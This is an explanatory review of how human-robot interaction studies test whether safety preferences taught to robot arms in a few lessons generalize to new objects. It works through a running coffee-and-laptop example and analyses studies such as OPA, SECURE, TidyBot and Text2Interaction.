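# How human-robot interaction studies measure whether taught safety behaviour generalizes

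## Teaching a robot what is safe, and what it means for the lesson to carry over

Human-robot interaction research studies how people and robots work together and share space. Some of it concerns robot arms that users can teach without writing code. In few-shot teaching, a person changes how the arm moves by giving it a handful of demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or sentences. Often the person is teaching a safety preference, meaning something they want the robot to avoid or keep to so that it does not harm people or damage things. Researchers frequently report that such lessons generalize, meaning that the robot also behaves well with objects and in rooms that the teacher never showed it.

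Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a desk without passing close to an open laptop. She guides the arm through a detour three times, and after that the robot makes the detour by itself. Her rule is that open drinks stay away from electronics, but she never tells the robot this or how it applies to other objects. Later, the laptop is replaced by a tablet, and then by a closed book. Under her rule, the robot should keep the coffee away from the tablet but may carry it straight over the book. If the robot has to carry a glass of water, it should handle it the same way as the coffee.

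The book is a lookalike, a test object that resembles a taught hazard but is harmless under the teacher's rule. It is flat, rectangular and roughly the size of a closed laptop. A different teacher might want drinks kept away from anything that water would ruin, and under her rule the book is a hazard too. Three detours around a laptop are consistent with both teachers' rules. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses the same scene to describe the usual failure, in which the robot learns to avoid laptops when the person meant to keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects.

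### Ways of giving the lesson

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) distinguishes three ways to teach a robot arm. A person can guide the arm through the whole task (a demonstration), push or twist it to fix part of a motion (a correction), or watch several motions and rank them. Many researchers call such a ranking a "preference", but "comparison" is less confusing because a safety preference is what the teacher wants, however she conveys it.

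A person can demonstrate a task to a robot without touching it. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures. Hand guidance was quickest, at about 17 to 24 seconds per demonstration compared with 26 to 65 for the joystick, but the robot must be safe to stand next to and hold.

Marking unsafe states requires less of the teacher. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops each run at the moment it becomes unsafe. The system then treats similar situations as suspect. The coffee teacher would stop the arm whenever the cup drifted towards the laptop, and would never have to show a better path.

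She could also just speak. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that starts from the sentence "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the laptop to the list of things the robot keeps track of, widens that entry to all electronics, and drops an irrelevant bowl. Unlike a demonstration, a sentence like this names the object and hints at the reason, but it is vague about distance. If the teacher asks the arm to stay "even further" from the laptop, FLEX uses the request only to identify which object matters. It learns from demonstrations how strongly to avoid that object.

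### What the robot keeps from the lesson

Some methods use the lessons to directly train a policy, the rule a robot uses to choose its next movement from what it senses. If the coffee robot simply imitates its teacher, the safety preference is encoded in the policy, where nobody can read it directly.

Other methods learn a reward function, a formula that scores movements so that those the person prefers score higher. The formula works on features, which are measurable properties of a movement or scene, such as the distance between cup and laptop. Both GIFT and FLEX use a weighted sum:

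R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is a movement from start to finish, each Φ is a feature, and each θ is the weight the robot has inferred for that feature. The robot then looks for the movement with the highest score. The list of features limits what the robot can learn. If the list includes distance to the laptop but nothing that registers a tablet, no choice of weights will make the arm avoid the tablet.

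A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a controller uses it to block actions that lead towards the unsafe ones. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition as ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For the coffee robot, let h be the distance from cup to laptop minus 30 centimetres, and let α(h) equal h per second. A cup 50 centimetres away may approach at no more than 20 centimetres per second, one 35 centimetres away at no more than 5 centimetres per second, and one 30 centimetres away may not approach at all. If the planned action breaks the condition, the controller substitutes the nearest action that meets it.

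The mathematics guarantees that the robot stays inside a defined safe region, but it does not determine which objects need one. That can depend on what the robot is carrying as well as on what is on the desk. For example, the safety filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) restricts how far the arm may tilt a cup of water and lifts the restriction for a dry sponge.

### The parts of a generalization claim

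"The robot's safety behaviour generalized" is shorthand for a longer statement with six parts.

- Who taught. The teacher may be a novice or the engineer who built the system, and the preference may be the teacher's own or one that the experimenters handed out. In the FLEX study twelve people wrote the corrections, but the experimenters had fixed the preferences beforehand.
- The teaching set, meaning the objects, scenes and tasks on which the person gave lessons. For the coffee robot this is one cup, one laptop and one desk.
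- What the robot learned. It may have a policy, a reward function, a set of suspect states, or only a recording. Vanc and colleagues say plainly that they measured how well the robot replayed demonstrations, and that this is no measure of generalization.
- The test set, meaning the objects, scenes and tasks on which the robot is scored after teaching. The difference between teaching and testing conditions is the distribution shift. It can be a new room full of new objects or the same laptop moved ten centimetres. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call the measurement of generalization "the Wild West of modern robotics", because researchers each choose their own tests and seldom explain the choice.
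- Who or what did the scoring. It could be a formula, an experimenter with a checklist, the teacher, or a person standing beside the arm.
- The comparison. Suppose the taught robot keeps the coffee clear of the tablet in 19 runs out of 20. If the tablet lay off the direct route, a robot with no lesson at all might have done the same.

*SafeMimic* (2025) presents a method by which a mobile robot imitates a person's demonstration. It reports "generalization capabilities" based on success rates of 100, 100 and 66 percent in three environments, which would fit three runs in each and one failure overall. One person gave the demonstrations, all for the task of putting an object on a shelf. The results are fair evidence that the method does not depend on one particular room, but they are not evidence that a safety preference carried over, because the percentages measure only how often the robot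 shelved the object.

### Three things called transfer

Researchers also use "transfer" for the same idea, and the word covers at least three different results.

The most familiar kind of generalization is a single learned policy that works on new objects. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), which trains a robot hand from human demonstrations, reports 76.7 percent success at picking up and placing novel objects, against 81.7 percent for the training objects. Each novel object had the same broad shape as a training object but differed in size, colour and surface texture. On the coffee desk, the equivalent would be the arm getting a firm grip on the glass of water. A robot that drops the glass is hardly safe, so the result has some bearing on safety, but the success rate doesn't show what the hand passed over on the way.

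Transfer can also mean that the robot applies a learned safety preference to new objects, as in the example of the tablet and the book. Amin and colleagues describe one way to do this. A language model receives the person's demonstrations alongside movements she did not choose, such as the shortest path, and infers the intent that explains the difference. When a new object appears, the language model assesses whether it is relevant to that intent. If the intent is to keep liquids away from electronics, the system scores movements near the tablet as if it were the laptop, and ignores the book. It does this without retraining the reward function.

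Such a system generalizes mostly from what the language model had already learned about tablets and water. The three detours only determined which part of that knowledge the system used. This works while the teacher wants what most people want. The FLEX study reports that its language model handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones, so a teacher who worries about the book and does not care about her old laptop would be a much harder test than one who worries about the tablet.

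The robot's success with the tablet is real transfer if the robot learned the rule the teacher meant. The transfer is superficial if the tablet merely looked enough like a laptop, or if the robot now keeps coffee away from everything. An observer cannot tell which of these happened from a test with only a tablet on the desk.

In the remaining sense, the person's skill at teaching carries over. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, gave ten novices augmented-reality cues for path, grip and speed while they practised demonstrating, and let ten others practise without the cues. Two months later, with no cues for anyone, the two groups taught robots to grasp fruit that had not been part of the teachers' training. Robots taught by the first group had a success rate 39 percentage points higher on average. The fruit was not new to the robots, because each participant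 recorded 30 demonstrations for every fruit and the researchers trained a fresh policy on each set. With this kind of skill, the coffee teacher would be better at teaching the arm about the tablet, but she would still have to teach it.

Engineers also use the word for moving a skill from a human hand to a robot hand, and for moving one from simulation to a physical arm. A system can do both without encountering an object outside its teaching set.

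### Why safety is harder to test than task success

Every rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task by the robot, shows whether the task succeeded, but safety violations appear less often. In a bottle-carrying test in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, people steering the arm were in violation 5 percent of the time without a safety filter and 0 percent with it. A robot that fails in one run out of fifty on average will complete ten runs without a failure about four times in five. Feldman and colleagues point out that failures may be rare simply because the policy is good, so as a robot improves, a short test reveals less about what is left to fix.

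Task success is a poor substitute for the missing data because a robot can finish the job and still hit someone along the way. *HARP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects around active people, addresses this by reporting collision-free success for each of its 37 tasks. A low score could mean either that the robot failed at the task or that it bumped into something. *HABIT* (2026) has a separate criterion for human safety, which requires the robot to finish its part of the work without hitting the person or touching anything the person is holding.

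People also disagree about what is safe. One owner is content if the coffee passes a hand's width from her laptop and another wants it at arm's length, so they would judge the same rollout differently. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a small drone flying near people who tolerate different speeds, and note that a cautious observer who stops runs early will produce a more cautious system. It also matters when people are asked. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that feedback people volunteered captured safety violations and discomfort that prompted feedback missed.

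A robot can avoid every violation by doing nothing. Ames and colleagues repeat an old distinction from computer science between safety, which requires that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which requires that good things eventually do. An arm that holds the coffee still, half a metre from the laptop, satisfies the barrier condition but never delivers the coffee. Real systems show milder versions of this problem. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *X-Safe* that performance suffers when existing collision safeguards fall back on stopping the robot. Studies therefore need to count completed tasks as well as violations. They also need to include objects like the book, which the robot should pass without a detour, because an arm that swings wide of everything can finish its tasks without any violations near the tablet.

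Safety also limits which robots researchers can use for comparison. The obvious baseline is an untaught robot, but researchers have good reason to keep it away from participants. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), which tested caregiving robots with five participants per scenario, dropped the condition without constraints from its meal-preparation trials because they involved sharp tools. In the FLEX study, participants watched a simulated arm because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. Both decisions were sensible, but the first means we don't know how those five participants would have rated an unconstrained arm holding a sharp tool.

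## Why a few lessons fit many different safety rules

A robot that has been shown three detours around a laptop has to infer why the teacher made them. Most systems that learn a reward function use inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the teacher's movements score well under some reward function and infers that function from them. Usually several functions fit, and they can produce different behaviour around a new object such as a tablet.

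### From movements to a reward function

The robot scores each movement by its weighted features, but it does not know the weights. Before any lesson, it has a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of weights.

It also needs a model of how the teacher chooses. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use the standard one, in which a person picks a movement τ with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

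P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

The sum runs over every movement τ′ the person could have made instead. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so Hwang and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. The exponential allows for an imperfect, or "Boltzmann-rational", teacher, who usually picks a good movement, sometimes a mediocre one and very rarely a terrible one.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each set of weights is, given the demonstration it saw. For each set, it multiplies the prior by the probability that a teacher with those weights would have given that demonstration. It then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1, which gives the posterior. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes how the same step handles several kinds of lesson at once. Demonstrations, corrections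 and comparisons each have their own probability under a given set of weights, and the robot multiplies these probabilities together.

### One desk and three candidate rules

Suppose the robot considers only three rules and gives each a probability of one third. The laptop rule keeps coffee away from this laptop, the electronics rule keeps it away from all electronics, and the every-object rule keeps it away from everything on the desk. The teacher can carry the cup straight over the laptop or around it. For simplicity, the length of the path does not matter to her.

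Under each rule the straight path scores −2 and the detour scores 0. A teacher who follows any of the three therefore takes the detour with probability

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.88

and the straight path with probability 0.12. When the robot sees a detour, it multiplies each third by 0.88 and divides by the total, which puts every rule back at one third. A second detour does the same, and so does a hundredth.

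Repeating the lesson gives the robot fairly strong evidence that there is something to avoid, but doesn't show how far the rule extends. A fourth candidate could be a teacher who doesn't care where the coffee goes and takes the detour half the time. If all four candidates start with a probability of one quarter, three detours reduce this teacher's probability to about 6 percent.

If the teacher carries the cup straight over a book, that demonstration has a probability of 0.5 under the laptop rule and the electronics rule, which penalize neither path, and 0.12 under the every-object rule. If the teacher later makes a detour around a tablet, that demonstration has a probability of 0.88 under the electronics rule and the every-object rule, and 0.5 under the laptop rule.

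| What the robot has seen | Laptop rule | Electronics rule | Every-object rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Any number of detours around the laptop | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, then one pass over the book | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| The same, then one detour around the tablet | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The pass over the book is evidence against the every-object rule, but it leaves the laptop and electronics rules tied until a second electronic device appears. The exact figures depend on the penalty of 2, which reflects how reliably the teacher follows her rule. With a penalty of 5, one pass over the book would reduce the probability of the every-object rule to below 1 percent, and the other two rules would still be tied.

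A robot can behave well on new objects without learning which rule is right. Suppose the robot in the second row, which has seen only the laptop, plans by averaging the reward over the three rules and subtracts 1 for the extra length of a detour. Carrying coffee over the tablet loses 2 under two of the three rules, or 1.33 on average, so the robot goes around. Carrying it over the book loses 2 under one rule, or 0.67 on average, so the robot goes straight. Both choices are what the electronics teacher wanted. But the lesson did not change the robot's beliefs about the three rules, so it would have made the same choices without it. The good score came from the list of candidate rules, which happened to include two that covered tablets and only one that covered books.

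### Why more of the same scene does not help

The tie can occur in problems of any size. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the policy a person follows in one fixed environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that nobody can identify the reward function by watching behaviour in a single task.

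Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the score of every state changes no decision, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every task only if they differ by such a constant. The laptop rule and the electronics rule differ by more than that, but whether the difference matters depends on where the robot will work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner often doesn't need to identify a single reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If this laptop is the only object that will ever be on the desk, the robot doesn't need to know which rule is right. But a researcher who reports that the lesson generalized is making a claim about desks with other objects, where the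 two rules can require different behaviour.

Demonstrations in different scenes help narrow down the possible rules. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant if the teacher is roughly Boltzmann-rational. The proof assumes that the person's whole policy in each environment is known, which is far more than anyone learns from three detours. For few-shot teaching, the practical lesson is that one demonstration with a tablet is more informative than many with the laptop.

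Corrections are also ambiguous, because one push can change several features at once. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of learning from a push, in which each weight changes in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. Suppose the coffee teacher nudges the cup 10 centimetres further from the laptop, and this also moves it 8 centimetres further from a book lying alongside. If the robot treats the two distances alike, the weight on distance from the book rises 80 percent as much as the weight on distance from the laptop. The teacher may not have been thinking about the book. Abi Nader and colleagues call this feature coupling.

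Their remedy is to let the teacher speak while she pushes. A language model picks out the features her words refer to, and the system keeps the weights on other features close to their old values. In a manipulation task and a driving simulator, this cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70 percent compared with learning from pushes alone. In the coffee desk example, "Stay away from the laptop" would rule out the book as the reason for the push. But it would not show whether the teacher's rule covers only the laptop or all electronics, because she could say it in either case.

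### Where the missing generality comes from

When the lessons fit many rules, something other than the lessons determines which one the robot follows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the common response to ambiguous data as adding constraints or assumptions until only one reward function fits. In few-shot teaching, these assumptions tend to come from the list of features, a pretrained policy or a language model.

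Features are the oldest of these. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot learns after four corrections to stop carrying coffee over a person's laptop. In another of the paper's examples, the person trades off the length of the robot's path, the height of the coffee above the table and the robot's distance from her. Because the list of features is so short, a few pushes are enough to set their weights. But whoever writes the list also decides how widely the lesson applies. The same four corrections teach a rule about the laptop if the feature is "distance to the laptop", and a rule about electronics in general if it is "distance to the nearest electronic device".

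*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* drops the list, on the grounds that people will want to teach things the engineers did not foresee. It trains a neural network to score the state of the robot and its surroundings directly. This lets a person teach almost anything, but the robot loses the list's guidance about which differences between scenes to ignore.

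Hwang and colleagues use a language model to supply some of that guidance. Their robot hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter. During training, the system randomly changes the numbers that don't matter and penalizes the reward function if its score changes. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time.

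That study's main comparison was with a rival method that lacked the built-in knowledge. The rival received the same demonstrations and sentences but no marks showing what was relevant, and it needed on average 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. On a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, and the researchers measured how much reward the robot lost when it did not choose the best available movement. The loss was 44.8 percent lower than the rival's when the language model supplied the marks, and 59.4 percent lower when the researchers supplied correct ones. This is good evidence that outside knowledge about relevance improves learning from few lessons. It is not evidence about the tablet, because the test scenes rearranged the same table, laptop and person, and none of the 19 numbers describes a second device.

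### Object Preference Adaptation

*Learning from Physical Human Feedback* (Shek, Chen and Liu, 2022) presents Object Preference Adaptation (OPA), a method meant to let a robot arm change its behaviour after a single push. OPA stores the lesson and the built-in knowledge in separate sets of numbers, which makes it unusually easy to see what a lesson contributes.

The policy learns from computer-generated paths before any person touches the robot. On some of these paths, the robot heads for a goal while nearby objects attract or repel it. On others, it turns to a fixed angle relative to an object's orientation, or ignores that orientation. Shek's master's thesis, *Learning from Physical Human Feedback* (2022), reports 3,000 generated paths each for position and orientation, and about 12 minutes of training for each of the two networks.

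The trained policy treats every object as pushing or pulling on the robot's hand. One network computes this force for all objects, using each object's distance and direction, whether it lies on the way to the goal, and a preference value specific to that object. For position, the preference is a single number on a scale from "attract" to "repel". For orientation, one number encodes whether the object's orientation matters and four encode the angle. The policy adds up the forces and moves in the resulting direction.

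When a person pushes the arm, OPA records where the push began and ended and draws a straight line between the two points. It then adjusts the preference values until the policy would have followed that line by itself. The network stays as it was. In Shek's thesis the update takes 5 small steps for position and 20 for orientation, and less than half a second altogether. (Orientation sometimes needs several attempts from different starting values, which adds a second or two.)

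When a person pushes the robot away from the laptop, OPA learns that the laptop repels. It learns how to curve around an obstacle and when to turn back towards the goal from the generated paths. A new object starts halfway between "attract" and "repel", so the policy ignores it. On the coffee desk, OPA could therefore detour around the laptop wherever the laptop stood and then carry the coffee straight over the tablet. More pushes at the laptop would not help, because OPA attaches preferences to individual objects and cannot represent a category such as electronics.

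In the thesis, ten students tested OPA by using a keyboard to correct a simulated arm in three tasks: carrying a fragile cup low over a table, presenting a pan at a chosen angle and holding a bowl under a scanner. In the cup task, they compared OPA with an arm that gave way when pushed but learned nothing. Without knowing which was which, they felt OPA understood them better and took less effort to correct. Two said it was sometimes unpredictable and could linger by the table or ignore the goal. In the pan task, the arm's final orientation was off by about 30 degrees on average. After each correction the task continued or restarted, so the students were judging whether the robot had learned from the correction. They were not asked to judge it with new objects.

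In the published paper, a real arm carried cans and had to learn to present them close to a person at a particular angle. The researchers taught each method in one scene and tested it in five others. OPA received one push and kept its errors low in all five. The neural-network method from *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* received ten pushes and matched OPA in the original scene, but did much worse in the new ones. An older method, which adjusts weights on ready-made features, had the lowest errors when the researchers gave it exactly the two features they were scoring. When they gave it a more realistic list, with 180 features for orientation alone, its orientation error rose sharply.

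The methods' rankings in those results depend largely on how well each method's built-in structure suited the task. The results support the claim that what OPA learned still applies when the layout changes. They provide little evidence about safety preferences, because the robot was learning to approach a person, and the lesson was about that person in every scene.

In a demonstration in the thesis, an inspector taught the arm to avoid obstacles and to turn boxes so that their barcodes faced him. When the arm moved on to cans, whose barcodes are elsewhere, he had to teach the orientation again because the policy has no information about what the arm is holding. That would be a serious gap for a safety preference, since a coffee cup and a dry sponge call for different behaviour around a laptop. Shek had also typed in the positions of the boxes, cans, obstacles and person by hand, so the robot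 did not have to recognize them.

Ambiguous corrections caused trouble in the same demonstration. When the inspector corrected only the angle of a box, the arm's position hardly changed, so almost any position preference would have fitted the correction. OPA tried several and kept the one with the smallest error, which often overwrote what it had learned about obstacles. Bayes' rule would have left those preferences unchanged, because a correction that fits every candidate equally well doesn't favour any of them. Shek fixed the problem by accepting a new preference only if it reduced the error significantly.

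### Testing without the lesson

Researchers can measure how much a lesson contributes to a robot's success with new objects by running the same robot on the same objects without the lesson. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) did this in *TidyBot* for household tidying, where a person gives a few examples of where things belong and a language model places the rest. Their benchmark has 96 scenarios, each with two to five possible places and two example objects per place. They ran it without the examples, and also with the examples but a different source of general knowledge.

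| What the system used | Correct places for new objects |
|---|---|
| Language model, no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, with a hand-built dictionary of word relations | 67.5% |
| Examples, with similarity of names in a text model | 77.8% |
| Examples, with similarity of names in an image-and-text model | 83.7% |
| Examples, with a language model placing objects directly | 78.5% |
| Examples, with a language model that first summarizes them as a rule | 91.2% |
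| A rule written by a person, with a language model applying it | 97.5% |

The lesson doubled the best system's score, but scores from the same examples ranged from 67.5 to 91.2 percent depending on the knowledge the system used to extend them. Wu and colleagues also found that an older language model did worse on new objects (75.7 percent) than on the examples (84.1 percent), partly because its summaries tended to list the example objects instead of stating a rule. A robot makes a similar mistake when it learns a safety rule about laptops but the person meant all electronics.

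The score without examples is low because Wu and colleagues chose preferences that differ from person to person, and common sense can't reveal whether someone keeps her shirts in a drawer or a closet. Many safety preferences are easier to guess. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* treats the danger of moving a cup of water above a laptop as common sense and builds it into a safety filter without anyone having to teach it. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model an image of the scene and the robot's instructions. The model first determines whether the robot should refuse the task. If not, it identifies pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the positions to avoid, and the robot adjusts its path around the resulting danger zones. A robot with such a system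 might well keep coffee away from a tablet before any lesson, so a study that taught it about a laptop and then tested it on a tablet would be measuring the vision-language model rather than the effect of the lesson.

Researchers can't assume that the untaught robot would have done well. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three pretrained models that score videos of robots at work, and compared their rankings with those of human evaluators. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of videos in the same order as the evaluators 72 to 77 percent of the time. For using tools, they agreed 52 to 62 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models still gave it a high score. A model may have learned that lids should not hit bowls and still miss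 the collision, so the only reliable way to learn what the untaught robot does is to run it.

The untaught run shows whether the lesson was necessary, but it may not show why the learned rule is so broad. Suppose the coffee robot's only relevant feature is distance to the nearest electronic device, with a weight of zero before teaching. Untaught, it carries coffee over the tablet. After a teacher demonstrates three detours around the laptop, it avoids the tablet too, because its only feature doesn't distinguish between the two devices. If the teacher cared only about her laptop, she could give the same three detours and then carry the coffee straight over the tablet. No weight would fit her rule, so the robot would still treat the two devices alike, however it resolved the conflict.

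## What is scored, and who decides that it was safe

To compare a taught robot with an untaught one, experimenters need a way to score what they do. Suppose both robots carry coffee past a tablet, the taught one with 25 centimetres to spare and the untaught one with 10. Experimenters can ask the teacher how safe each run felt, but she may rate both the same if she was looking for a book at the time. They can check each run against a preference they assigned. If that preference calls for 20 centimetres, only the taught robot met it. They can also count violations of a fixed limit. If a violation means touching the tablet, neither robot committed one.

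### Feeling safe and being safe

When participants rate safety, they report how safe they felt. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) distinguishes this perceived safety from physical safety, which depends on measurable factors such as distance and speed. The two can differ, since people can fear a robot too weak to injure them seriously or feel calm while a knife passes just behind them.

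Their safety index combines the two in one formula:

S = ((d − b − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

Here d is the distance in metres between person and robot, and b is the distance the robot needs to stop. The constants are the outer limit of "intimate" space and the start of "public" space in research on personal distance. Scores are clipped to the range 0 to 1. The exponent ρ differs from person to person, so the same physical situation can get different scores. Someone standing 2 metres from a stationary robot gets a score of 0.48 if her ρ is 1, 0.23 if it is 2 and 0.69 if it is 0.5.

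To estimate ρ, the researchers ran a simulated medical evacuation with a wheeled robot and 61 participants, mostly students. The robot carried 31 of them as casualties, and the other 30 stood along its route. Each person rated safety after each of six trials, which differed in the robot's speed and in whether a hidden operator was driving it. The researchers fitted ρ to the ratings afterwards, so it never influenced the robot. They found that perceived safety depended on the participant's role and was higher when people were in a positive emotional state and the robot behaved predictably.

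A teaching method could therefore get better safety ratings by making the arm move more smoothly, even if the cup passed just as close to the tablet. Ratings can't replace a measurement of distance, but they are still worth collecting because people won't want to use a robot that makes them feel unsafe.

### Rating a learned barrier function

SECURE is a system that learns a control barrier function from ordinary users. Its main user study, reported in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), relied entirely on ratings.

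To learn where the barrier function should change sign, SECURE needs examples of both safe and unsafe states. It treats every state in a person's demonstrations as safe. Nobody should have to demonstrate a collision, so the unsafe examples are "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could do any harm. A user can supply them by holding her arm closer to the stationary robot than she would like. A neural network h then learns to make this total as small as possible:

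L = Σ max(−h(s), 0) over safe states + Σ max(h(s), 0) over near-dangerous states

A safe state adds to the total only if h is negative there, and a near-dangerous state adds to it only if h is positive.

While the robot works, its policy proposes a batch of possible actions. SECURE predicts the state each action would lead to and keeps the actions that satisfy the barrier condition. If too few pass, it draws a more varied batch. It then averages the safe actions, so the arm still moves roughly as the policy proposed. If the average is safe, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it uses the safe action closest to the average.

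In the first session of the user study, each of the twelve participants guided the arm five times through placing a cup of coffee on a table. The robot then replayed the movement and paused at four points. At each pause, participants moved their own arm around the robot to show which positions they considered safe or unsafe, and tilted the cup to show which angles were acceptable. The session took 45 to 60 minutes and produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person. Five demonstrations count as few-shot teaching, but the barrier function also depended on these thousands of labelled states.

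In the second session, the robot placed the coffee while the participant fetched one of four books and turned to particular pages. Each participant did this twelve times, three in each of four conditions, and rated every episode. The conditions differed in whether the policy and the barrier function came from the participant's own data or from everyone's pooled data.

| Policy learned from | Barrier learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
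|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Pooled data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Pooled data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the conditions, but with twelve participants they could easily have missed a real one. They point out that a personal barrier with a pooled policy scored highest on all three measures. But a personal barrier with a personal policy scored lowest on all three. Averaged over the two policies, safety scores were 33.4 for personal barriers and 34.3 for the pooled barrier. They differed more between policies, averaging 35.4 for the pooled policy and 32.3 for personal ones. The ratings therefore give no general reason to prefer a barrier that a person taught for herself.

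The participants' comments are more favourable to personal barriers. One participant described hers as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". With the pooled barrier, one person felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face, and another complained that it kept its distance even when there was plenty of room. A barrier that is too loose for one person and too strict for another can still get a good average rating.

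All four conditions included a barrier, so no participant rated the same policy with it switched off. The high scores therefore don't show that the barrier made anyone safer, because the policy might have kept the coffee away from people anyway. Both safety scores were also participants' opinions. A camera was already tracking each person's forearm, so the researchers could have counted how often the robot entered the kind of state that person had marked as too close.

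The researchers did compare methods without a barrier in a separate test, in which the robot cut tofu with a knife. They gave the demonstrations themselves and used their own arms as the obstacle. The training data consisted of 450 safe and 450 near-dangerous states, and they tested each method in ten episodes. A policy that simply copied the demonstrations finished the task seven times, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which SECURE builds on, finished it eight times, but both behaved dangerously in all ten episodes. SECURE finished nine times and had no dangerous episodes.

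A difference of ten to none is strong evidence that the barrier worked in that scene, although ten episodes provide little information about rare failures. The evidence for the claimed 12.5 percent improvement in task completion is much weaker, because the improvement amounts to one additional success. In another demonstration, the robot kept cutting when an arm was nearby but out of its way, so it had not simply learned to stop whenever it detected an arm.

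The coffee study and the knife test kept the cup, the knife and the tasks the same and mainly varied the position of a person's arm. The robot's description of the scene contained its joint positions, the object in its hand, the person's forearm, and the tofu or the target for the cup. It had no entry for a laptop or a tablet, so a lesson about one could not have carried over to the other. The knife test supports the narrower claim that a barrier taught with some arm positions also works with other positions.

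### What 83 and 94 percent of participants agreed with

Percentages of satisfied users can be harder to interpret than average ratings. In *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024), a robot handed people a screwdriver. The system uses a language model to turn an instruction into a sequence of actions, a formula for scoring possible movements, and settings for a safety controller. The headline results are that 83 percent of users (15 of 18) agreed that the system integrated their preferences into the robot's plan, and 94 percent (17 of 18) preferred it to the baseline. Sixteen of the participants had previous experience in robotics.

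Participants first watched the arm with three controller settings and chose one. They then experienced two kinds of handover: a baseline that planned only for a successful handover, and Text2Interaction, which followed the researchers' instruction to point the handle towards the person so that it would be comfortable to grab. Finally, each participant gave an instruction in their own words, and the robot carried out the task again.

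The 94 percent figure compares the baseline with the researchers' instruction. It shows that people prefer to receive a screwdriver handle first, and the baseline had no reason to hand it over that way. The 83 percent figure comes from a general question about Text2Interaction, not about any one stage. Neither figure directly measures whether the robot did better with a participant's own instruction. The relevant result is that 67 percent, or 12 people, preferred the behaviour that followed their own instruction to the behaviour that followed the researchers'.

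An existing controller, designed to meet industrial safety standards, limited the arm's movements near people, so the participants were not judging whether the robot might hurt them. Its slowest setting allowed contact at no more than 5 centimetres per second, and its fastest allowed 20. Half the participants chose the fastest setting and half chose the middle one. A group with less experience of robots might have chosen differently. Everyone received the same kind of screwdriver in the same task, so this study did not test new objects.

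Text2Interaction tested new instructions in simulation on 15 object-rearrangement tasks. The researchers wrote a formula for the correct preference in each task by hand and used it to score the robot. Their method did much better than a baseline that ignored preferences, but it had trouble with vague instructions such as placing an object as far left as possible. People can reasonably interpret that instruction in different ways, but the formula accepted only one. A low score could mean that the robot had misunderstood the instruction or that it had understood it differently from the researchers.

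### Scoring against an assigned preference

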